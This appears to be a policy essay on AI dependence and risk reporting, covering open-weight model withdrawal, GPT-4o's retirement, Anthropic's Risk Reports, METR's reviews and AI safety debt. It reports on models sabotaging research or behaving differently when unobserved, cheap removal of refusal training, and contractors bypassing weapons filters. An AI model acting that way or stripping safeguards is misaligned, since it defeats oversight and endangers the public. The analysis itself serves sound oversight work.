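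An AI register could copy DORA's identification codes, subcontractor ranks and questions about replacing a supplier. It would also need fields that DORA lacks, such as the model's name and version and the date of the last exit test. Regulators should define "easily substitutable" themselves, for example as replaceable within 30 days. They should also require firms to name the model's developer for every function, critical or not, because most shared models could otherwise stay hidden.

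Within finance, adding these fields to the existing register would be cheaper than creating a second one, and would suit the authorities that the Financial Stability Board interviewed, which preferred to keep their frameworks technology-neutral. The design is harder to copy outside finance because DORA relies on firms that already have a supervisor and a standard identification code. A dental practice with an AI receptionist may have neither. Model developers would be easier to ask because they know which customers pay them, but a developer may know only that it sells to a software company, not that 300 dental practices use that company's product to answer the phone.

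## Released models that are hard to withdraw

Supervisors may be unable to get a model out of service even if they know which firms use it. Nobody can recall copies that users already have. A developer that runs the model itself can switch it off, but may switch it back on if users object strongly enough.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, so the developer can change or stop it for everyone at once. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that day (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).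 Its other models kept running (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again by July 1 (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

The developer of an open-weight model could not carry out an order to withdraw it, because anyone who has downloaded the model's files can run them without contacting the developer. An improved version is a separate set of files, which users can download or ignore. Existing copies keep working even if the developer deletes the originals from its website.

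The developer cannot count the copies either. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, records downloads but not what happens next. A company might copy one download to a thousand servers, or delete it after testing. Users can also train a model further on their own data and publish the result as a new model, called a derivative. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Hugging Face had more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. That figure leaves out derivatives that companies keep private.

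Safeguards may not survive these changes. Some of a hosted model's safeguards, such as request filters and account bans, are outside the model, and someone running a downloaded copy can leave them out. The downloaded files do include the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can weaken it because it is stored in the same adjustable numbers as everything else the model has learned. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove safeguards easily. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can add protection only to later versions.

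Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. Restricting a hosted model may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months.

### The House chairs' warning

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US congressional committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairs compare these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

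The chairs used three companies as examples. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the details:

- Airbnb runs modified Qwen models for customer support on computers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.
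- The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

DoorDash's $5,000 threshold leaves out cheaper models, however important they are.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report as warning that removing such models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairs' foreword bases that warning on Huawei and ZTE equipment and the spread of Chinese-made DJI drones. It says that replacing AI models "can take months of work". DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

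Removing Chinese models from the whole economy could still take years, because companies would first have to find them. The chairs point out that a model can be renamed and built into other products without any mention of its origin, which makes it much harder to trace than equipment. A company using Cursor, for example, would have had no reason to list Moonshot AI as a supplier. The "AI bill of materials" that the chairs recommend, a list of the models inside a product, would help. But the comparison with Huawei is weak evidence about cost, since replacing a model does not require sending crews to thousands of phone masts.

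Companies also need something to switch to. The report found that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. If that gap closed, removing the Chinese models would become easier even if the systems that use them stayed the same.

### Why companies choose open weights

In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China quoted the company's explanation that Qwen is "fast and cheap". Airbnb and DoorDash pay for computing but have paid the models' developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committee chairs acknowledged the appeal of competitive abilities, lower costs and greater customization in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

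Open weights also protect a company from losing access to a model. A business that had built its product on Fable 5 lost the model on the evening of June 12, but one running its own copy of Qwen could not have lost it that way. According to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models partly because the US government's decisions about access to advanced models are unpredictable.

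This independence has limits, because a downloaded model will eventually fall behind newer ones. According to the House report, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A company could then keep its old copy but might have to pay for a better model or do without one.

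Open weights also make outside scrutiny easier. Researchers can test the exact version a company runs as often as they like, without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot change it between testing and use. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Tests can miss such behaviour if nobody thinks to look for it, and the chairs warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect every difference.

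For a customer-support assistant, these advantages probably outweigh being unable to recall the model. The balance is worse for a model that can build cyberattacks, because most of the people it could harm aren't the ones saving money on it. According to the House report, the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, can build cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. The report estimates that cutting the Zhipu model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% costs $4,400.

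### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI could switch off GPT-4o in ChatGPT at any time, but it needed two attempts to retire the model. It removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Some people had grown attached to the model's people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

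OpenAI (2026) later said it reversed the decision because some subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI used this feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it did not reverse the decision. It said the improvements were now in place and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

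*OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* puts the 0.1% of ChatGPT users who still used GPT-4o each day at about 800,000 people. The percentage understates demand among people who could still use the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. A daily figure also misses most of the people who used GPT-4o once a week.

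After retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, OpenAI still offered it through its API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A count of models available in ChatGPT would have fallen that day, even though a company that had built GPT-4o into an app did not have to change anything.

OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o because it was an old product, not because it was dangerous. OpenAI might have ignored the protests in August if the model had a serious safety flaw. The case is better evidence that some users will resist losing a model than that a developer would give in to them during an emergency.

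### Measuring entrenchment

Developers and regulators have no agreed way to measure how hard a model is to remove. Four possible measures are the time needed to replace it, the share of functions that stop without it, the result of a tested fallback, and the number of old versions still running. Here is how they apply to the two cases:

| Measure | Chinese models at US companies | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
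|---|---|---|
| Time to replace | Up to six months for one DoorDash model; almost none for most uses | About six months between the two withdrawals |
| Functions that stop | Usage figures do not show this | Almost none |
| Tested fallback | The chairs asked DoorDash for its plans | Failed in August 2025; held in February 2026 |
| Old versions running | Nobody can count them all | OpenAI can count them |

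Time to replace is the most useful of these measures if companies report more than an average. Suppose a company has 25 models, and 24 would take a day each to replace while one would take 180 days. The average is about eight days, which doesn't describe any of them. It would be better to list the slowest replacements individually, along with what each model does.

The time taken to replace a model should be counted until the replacement works well enough, so somebody has to define "well enough." OpenAI had a replacement for GPT-4o on the first day, and it was good enough for most users. People who valued the old model's warmth waited another six months for an adequate replacement or never got one.

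The share of functions that stop is the number of functions that would fail without the model divided by the number that use it. Airbnb's figures are not enough to calculate it. If Qwen disappeared, staff might have to read 250,000 support cases without summaries, which would be slower but might not stop the service. If the assistant failed, guests might wait hours for help. Airbnb would have to switch each model off briefly to find out which functions would stop.

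The share of functions that stop working is a poor measure of how hard GPT-4o was to withdraw. ChatGPT kept answering questions after OpenAI withdrew the model in August, so that share was close to zero, yet OpenAI reversed the decision within days. Counting broken functions works for a payment system, but it doesn't capture the loss of a companion, because people missed the model itself.

The record of a fallback test shows when a company last tried working without a model and what happened. In July the chairs asked DoorDash for monthly usage by function and its contingency plans for replacing Chinese models, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*. DoorDash's answers, like banks' exit plans, may not show whether anyone has tried the plans. The June shutdown was an unplanned test for every company using Fable 5. Regulators would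 have learned more by asking those companies how long their services were down than by reading their plans.

The developer of a hosted model can easily report how many old versions are still running, because every request passes through its computers. OpenAI, for example, could publish how many customers still use GPT-4o through the API and how many requests they send. Companies running an open-weight model could each count their own copies, but the developer could not add them up. The count should separate versions with known weaknesses from the rest, because age alone does not make a version dangerous. A company might keep an old model because it has tested that model thoroughly.

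### Why downloads don't measure use

Nobody can count the running copies of open-weight models, so people often count downloads instead. The House report says Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading repository. Download counts are weak evidence of how much people use a model.

A software team's test server that fetches a new copy of a model 50 times a day will make 18,250 downloads a year without serving any customers. Airbnb could in principle handle all its daily exchanges and summaries with models it had downloaded only once. DoorDash downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and some of those downloads may have been only for testing.

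Downloads are also a flow, and a running total of them would not fall when users deleted their copies. To estimate how many copies are in use, an analyst would need to know how many copies each download produced and how long each one stayed in service, and neither figure exists.

Even the share of downloads depends heavily on the method. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* puts China's share at 17.1% and America's at 15.8% for the year to August 2025. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* puts them at 44.2% and 27.9% for 2025, counting downloads in a model's first year. China leads in both counts, by about 1 percentage point in the first and about 16 in the second. The first count leaves about two thirds of downloads to everyone else and the second leaves 28%, so the two must classify downloads very differently.

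Data on requests come closer to measuring use. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models, sent 60% of its American traffic to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. Traffic is measured by the amount of text processed, so a model that handles long documents counts for more than one that answers short questions. The figure also leaves out companies that run models on their own computers, and according to the House report, spending on services like OpenRouter could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are. OpenRouter's customers may also be atypical, because a company that signs up for a service that switches between models is probably less tied to any one of them than Airbnb is to Qwen.

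A survey would be slower but more informative. Regulators could ask a random sample of companies which models and versions they run and for what purpose. Companies could report only the models they know about, so Cursor's customers would not have named Moonshot AI. The survey would also miss individuals, and Hedlin notes that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

### Replacing the model but keeping the dependence

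Suppose a company uses a Chinese model for 20 functions, then moves 18 of them to an American model and returns the other two to its staff. It no longer uses the Chinese model, but it still depends on AI for 18 functions. If the American model is hosted, the company has also replaced a copy that nobody could take away with a service that the supplier could switch off. The switch may still be worthwhile if the Chinese model had a hidden weakness.

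The replacement may make the company's dependence on AI harder to end, because a more capable model can take on more of the work. Anyone measuring time to replace should therefore estimate both how long the company would need to switch to another model and how long it would need to become able to work without AI.

OpenAI made GPT-4o easier to retire partly by giving newer models more of the warmth its users had missed. Someone who had relied on GPT-4o for company could move to GPT-5.2 and rely on it just as much. Other users did not want the replacement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some were making their own substitutes. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o in ChatGPT would not include these.

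## Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports

Nobody can count every copy of an open-weight model, but a developer can report on all the models it runs itself. Anthropic published Risk Reports of this kind in February and August 2026. They assess the company's models together instead of one release at a time, and they include models the public cannot use. Under the current rules, each report has a closing date and reviews the previous edition, like a balance sheet, but it rates risks in words.

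### All the models on one date

With each new model, Anthropic also publishes a "system card" that mainly describes tests of that model. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's activities as a whole, including the safeguards around its models, and gives each category of risk an overall rating.

Risk Reports also cover older models that are still in service. Anthropic's most capable model in February was Claude Opus 4.6, which had filters meant to stop people using it to make biological weapons. Many customers were still using Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model with less extensive protections. Sonnet 4's protections would be mostly outside the scope of a system card for Opus 4.6, but the Risk Report assessed both models.

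The Risk Reports also cover unreleased models. The August edition includes "Model 2", which is more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and heavily used by Anthropic's staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so system cards alone might never have mentioned it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets the rules for these reports. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. The report published on August 14 has a coverage date of July 15. The next is due by mid-February 2027.

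The report must cover every public model in service on the coverage date. It must cover an internal model only if Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research or decides that it could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic built five more internal models about as risky as Model 2 and did not use them for such research, the next report could leave them out.

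If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it must publish a separate assessment without waiting for the next periodic Risk Report. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) provided this assessment for Claude Mythos Preview.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also describe notable cases in which its safeguards differed from what it had previously reported, any safety goals it missed, and decisions it made between reports to start using risky internal models, which it must review. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report and then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

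### From "very low" to "low"

The February report rated four categories of risk, and Anthropic changed something about each of them by August:

| Category | Rating in February | Change by August |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible | Raised to low, under the new name "misalignment in high-stakes settings" |
| Automated research | Very low | Less confidence that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress |
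| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | February's rating corrected to low |
| New types of chemical and biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Narrower definition of the danger threshold |

Sabotage here means a model using its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Automated research is a concern because AI could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between or within countries.

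Two ratings in the table rose from "very low" to "low", for different reasons. Anthropic judged that its July models posed a higher sabotage risk than its February ones. For known weapons, it decided that the February rating had been wrong when it was issued.

Anthropic raised the sabotage rating because it had become less certain, not because it had found the models more dangerous. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, while maintaining that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior staff argued on both sides.

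Anthropic disclosed those incidents on July 30, after the coverage date, though at least one dated from April. Its policy allows a report to include newer information. Similarly, in accounting, if a customer goes bankrupt in January, a company may still write off the debt in its accounts for the year that ended on December 31, because the customer was probably already in trouble by then.

Anthropic later discovered a fourth incident, which also affects the February rating. It occurred in January and, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of February's sabotage assessment. Anthropic did not know about the incident when it rated the sabotage risk "very low".

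### Splitting up the expected harm

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment rating on eight claims, most of which concern parts of a single sum. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses each one in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Roughly, a model is misaligned when its processing includes something, other than an honest mistake, that could influence its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to the model's published principles.

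The report divides misalignment into three kinds. Anthropic already has reason to believe that some exists. Some might exist unnoticed and affect the model's behaviour across many situations, in which case testing should normally reveal it. The rest might exist unnoticed and appear only in narrow circumstances. For each kind, the calculation is:

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent

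Anthropic does not put numbers on these terms, but an invented example shows how they interact. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a hidden fault that would cause $10 billion of harm without safeguards. Safeguards would prevent 90% of that harm, so the expected harm is 0.01 × $10 billion × 0.1, or $10 million.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is much better at concealing its behaviour than the developer's tests suggest. In that case, a fault is more likely to have gone unnoticed and safeguards are less likely to prevent the harm. If the chance of a fault is then 20% and safeguards fail to prevent 80% of the harm, the expected harm is $1.6 billion. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives about $90 million, nine times the first answer, and about $80 million of that comes from the unlikely case in which the developer has misjudged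 the model.

This supports Anthropic's decision to raise a rating because of uncertainty alone. It also shows why the terms cannot be estimated separately. If the developer averaged the chance of a fault and the chance that safeguards fail separately over both cases, then multiplied the two averages, it would get only $26 million. Anthropic acknowledges the connection, saying that several of its other claims fail if its models have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

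Mowshowitz objects that the formula is an accounting identity, true by definition but with terms nobody knows how to measure. That is fair, but an identity can still be useful, because an author using it has to say which term an argument is about. Mowshowitz also questions the distinction between widespread and narrow misalignment, since a model might be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it. Such misalignment could affect most real use and still not appear in tests.

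Mowshowitz also objects that the overall rating could never have been "very low", whatever Anthropic concluded about the other claims. One of the eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

### Eleven months without filters

The correction to February's weapons rating concerns the filters that block help with biological weapons on Anthropic's more capable models. The company began using models with these filters in May 2025. The filters check conversations as they happen, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors write and rate conversations to help train the models.

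The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so the exchanges never reached Anthropic's usual checks. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, but often not thoroughly enough to keep out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired.

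Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations covered material with both harmless and harmful uses.

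Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That seems reasonable, but people read only what a model had flagged, so they would not have seen anything it missed. The sample of exercise transcripts was also small, at 30 of 378. Even if none of those 30 was a disguised attempt at misuse, standard statistics would still allow for about 34 such attempts among the 378.

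A second problem with the same platforms came to light in April 2026, when an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use its models outside their assigned work. This route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took the model's files or reached customer data.

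As far as Anthropic can tell, no contractor did any harm through the gap in the filters, so an incident count would have been zero both while the gap was open and after it closed. A balance would have included the gap from May 2025, when people began using the models without that protection. The February report put the recognition boundary in the wrong place and left the gap out because, as Anthropic later wrote, the company "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

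Accountants treat this kind of mistake differently from a forecast that turns out wrong. If a company learns in June that more customers will default than it expected in December, it changes its current figures but not December's. It restates December's accounts if it learns that they omitted a warehouse. The filter gap is similar to that omission, because the filters were already off when Anthropic published its February rating. Most re-estimates of US student loans, by contrast, reflect later evidence about borrowers.

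Anthropic could express the correction only as a change from "very low" to "low", so readers cannot tell whether it now thinks the February risk was slightly higher than it had reported or ten times higher. Still, it corrected a published safety judgement when it could have fixed the filters and changed only the next rating. It also warned that the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely.

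### METR's reviews

Anthropic has to commission an outside review only when a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and is too heavily redacted for readers to meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review, but The Next Web noted in August that it had not done so. METR, an independent evaluator, nevertheless reviewed parts of both reports.

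METR's most critical review concerned the February report's section on automated research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

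Sample size matters a great deal in a survey like this. If ten researchers all say a model could not replace them, as many as a quarter of their colleagues might still say it could, at 95% confidence. If a hundred researchers all say it could not, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but METR argued that AI might speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of it.

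Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Without that evidence, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion.

Anthropic shared non-public material with METR for the review. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review to cover the anticipated changes, but it recommended reading the first, which assessed the report as METR originally received it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review, so outsiders have to take some of METR's reasoning on trust as well.

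By August, the disagreement was over Anthropic's threshold for treating automated AI research as a serious danger. The threshold is met once AI can replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or once AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and further acceleration seems likely. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, so the effective scale of AI grows 3 × 3, or ninefold. At double that pace, one year brings two normal years of growth, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

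In August Anthropic judged that its research had become significantly faster but had not yet doubled in speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR also estimated the pace of progress at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result as roughly twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Because that range extends well to either side of a doubling, the estimate alone does not establish whether the pace has doubled.

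Anthropic had also changed the definition on July 8, a week before the coverage date, to specify that the threshold would not be crossed if AI were only making up for a slowdown from other causes. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall pace gives little reason to expect that. The argument is sensible, but the threshold also helps decide when an outside review becomes compulsory, and Anthropic both writes the definition and judges whether its models meet it.

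Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This concern is legitimate because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be dangerous. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing.

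A third review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had stricter limits on access. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, check the misalignment section. According to The Next Web, the model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes to produce a review, which Anthropic published. The review first acknowledged that a Claude model was assessing claims about Claude models. It found the section largely faithful but too reassuring in one place. It also argued that Anthropic could have published a general description of a fully redacted incident, which the review described as among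 the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. They are useful because the model had seen internal records, but a model that may itself be misaligned is a poor choice as the only auditor of a report on misalignment.

### What the ratings cannot show

When Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February, it said they "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026). But the reports' ratings are verbal, so readers can't add "low" to "very low" or calculate how far "low" is from the next rating up. If Anthropic doubled its number of customers and the expected harm doubled as a result, the rating might be "low" both before and after.

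A footnote in the February report comes closest to a common unit. Anthropic reasons there that if sabotage by AI made some other catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm of the sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe. This compares the two risks without requiring an estimate of either. Anthropic could also publish rough ranges, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year". The ranges would be unreliable, but outsiders could see how much they were corrected from one edition to the next.

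Comparisons over time are also difficult because the definitions keep changing. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8. One revision changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web. Anthropic made the change to match the danger it has in mind more closely. Mowshowitz considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways a model could help attackers. A model that crossed the old threshold might fall below the new one even if its capabilities stayed the same, much as Senegal's debt ratio fell when statisticians revised its GDP.

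Anthropic also chooses which dangers to rate. The reports cover only catastrophes, and Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not a separate category. The ratings include no estimate of how many businesses would stop working if Claude failed, which an insurer might want to know. The reports also don't keep a running total, with additions and retirements, that would show how many customers still use each old model and how many stopped during the period. The February report includes Sonnet 4 because it was the most capable model under weaker protections, not because Anthropic was counting old installations.

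The reports describe one company, but for each risk category, the February edition also discusses the risk Anthropic's models add to what other developers have already created, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second scenario is hypothetical. Other developers may have weaker safeguards, and people running open-weight models can remove safeguards altogether, so a "low" rating from Anthropic is little evidence of the total risk.

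Disclosing risks can also make a company look worse. The OECD's news monitor added an entry for the August report itself, titled *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). Anthropic's decision to publish an assessment therefore raised the monitor's count of incidents and hazards, while a developer that published nothing would have avoided that entry.

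### Reports in place of firm limits

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy was built around limits, and the 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, which introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

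Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that this broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. Reviewing the August report, Mowshowitz added that a commitment is meant to hold even when the company thinks a particular case should not count. A developer in a hurry to release a model can usually find a reason why the case is an exception. Mowshowitz accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a model is about to cross one.

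Anthropic defends the change by arguing that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that lists of required controls were too rigid for future models and that thresholds were hard to measure. In February it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its research thresholds, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

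Some conditional limits remain. Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary when it has a significant lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match competitors' safety measures, delaying if needed, when it has strong evidence that all of them can make such a case. In other situations it may pause but does not have to. Neither promise covers the hardest situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

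The collective-action argument is strongest for a long pause. It is weaker for safeguards that take little money or effort, because Anthropic could have kept a firm promise to run its weapons filters on every platform without falling behind anyone. The current policy does include a plan to maintain or improve those protections, and it requires Anthropic to report when its practice departs from the description.

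Governments' experience with deficit targets suggests that developers will be more willing to look for problems if they have to report risks rather than keep them below a limit. Countries that had to keep deficits below 3% of GDP had a reason to hide debts, and a developer that had to stop work at a certain rating would have a similar reason to avoid looking for problems. Anthropic had little to lose by admitting that February's rating was too low, since the admission did not oblige it to withdraw a model. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Risk Reports but now credits them with revealing a lot of information that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

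The drawback is that an honest report of rising risk may change nothing. If Anthropic rated a risk "high" and justified continuing partly on the grounds that competitors posed similar dangers, it would need the board and the Trust to approve the report, but the policy sets no rating at which development must stop.

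## The proposed AI safety debt register

Anthropic's Risk Reports sum up each category of risk in a word or two, such as "low", without listing every weakness behind the rating or the cost of fixing each one. *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (Wallich and Douglas, 2026) proposes that developers keep a more detailed record, a register of their "AI safety debt", meaning the gaps in their protections. This is probably the closest proposal yet to an accrual account of AI risk, because a developer could record a gap before it had hurt anyone. Nobody appears to have reported a trial of the register.

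### From unfinished code to unsafe AI

The idea of debt in engineering comes from ordinary software. Cunningham (1992), in *Technical Debt*, compared releasing first-draft code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up development if programmers soon repay it with a rewrite, but an organisation that never repays it can come to a standstill. The comparison came from work on WyCash, a program described as a large financial application in Cunningham's list of publications, *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*.

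Suppose a shop's programmers save a day by typing the sales tax rate into 40 places in their code instead of storing it once. Whenever the rate changes, they have to find and edit all 40. The day it would take to rewrite the code is the principal, and the time they lose at each tax change is the interest.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argues that machine learning adds debts that are harder to see. The behaviour of these systems depends on data as well as code, and programmers have fewer tools for tracing who uses data than who uses code. One team might save a model's predictions in a shared file, and another might build a product on them without telling anyone. When the first team improves its model, it may break that product. Sculley and colleagues at Google call the second team an "undeclared consumer". In the terms of an AI balance,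 its product is a deployed dependency that nobody has listed.

Technical debt can also do no visible harm until it suddenly becomes expensive. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code still in its system. A list of unused code might have included that code beforehand, when a list of past losses from it would have been empty.

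*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) has since connected technical debt with safety by matching types of debt with the problems they can cause. Poor documentation, for example, makes a model's logic harder for outsiders to understand. Safety debt is broader, because a system can have it even if its code is tidy and well documented. A flawlessly written filter is still inadequate if the model behind it has learned to do something the filter was not designed to catch.

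### Principal, interest and exposure

Wallich and Douglas define AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the approach it needs. They divide it into principal, interest and exposure. If the terms work as they do for a loan, the principal is the cost of closing a gap today and the interest is what delay adds to that cost. Exposure, which has no counterpart in an ordinary loan, concerns the harm that could happen while the gap is open.

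They argue that this debt is growing rapidly in the most advanced AI systems, because developers racing for new capabilities often choose safeguards that will not work on more advanced, less transparent models. The debt can therefore grow without anyone weakening a safeguard, because the gap between the protections a model has and those it needs widens if it becomes more capable while its protections stay the same. The argument is plausible, but measuring the growth would require completed registers from at least two dates.

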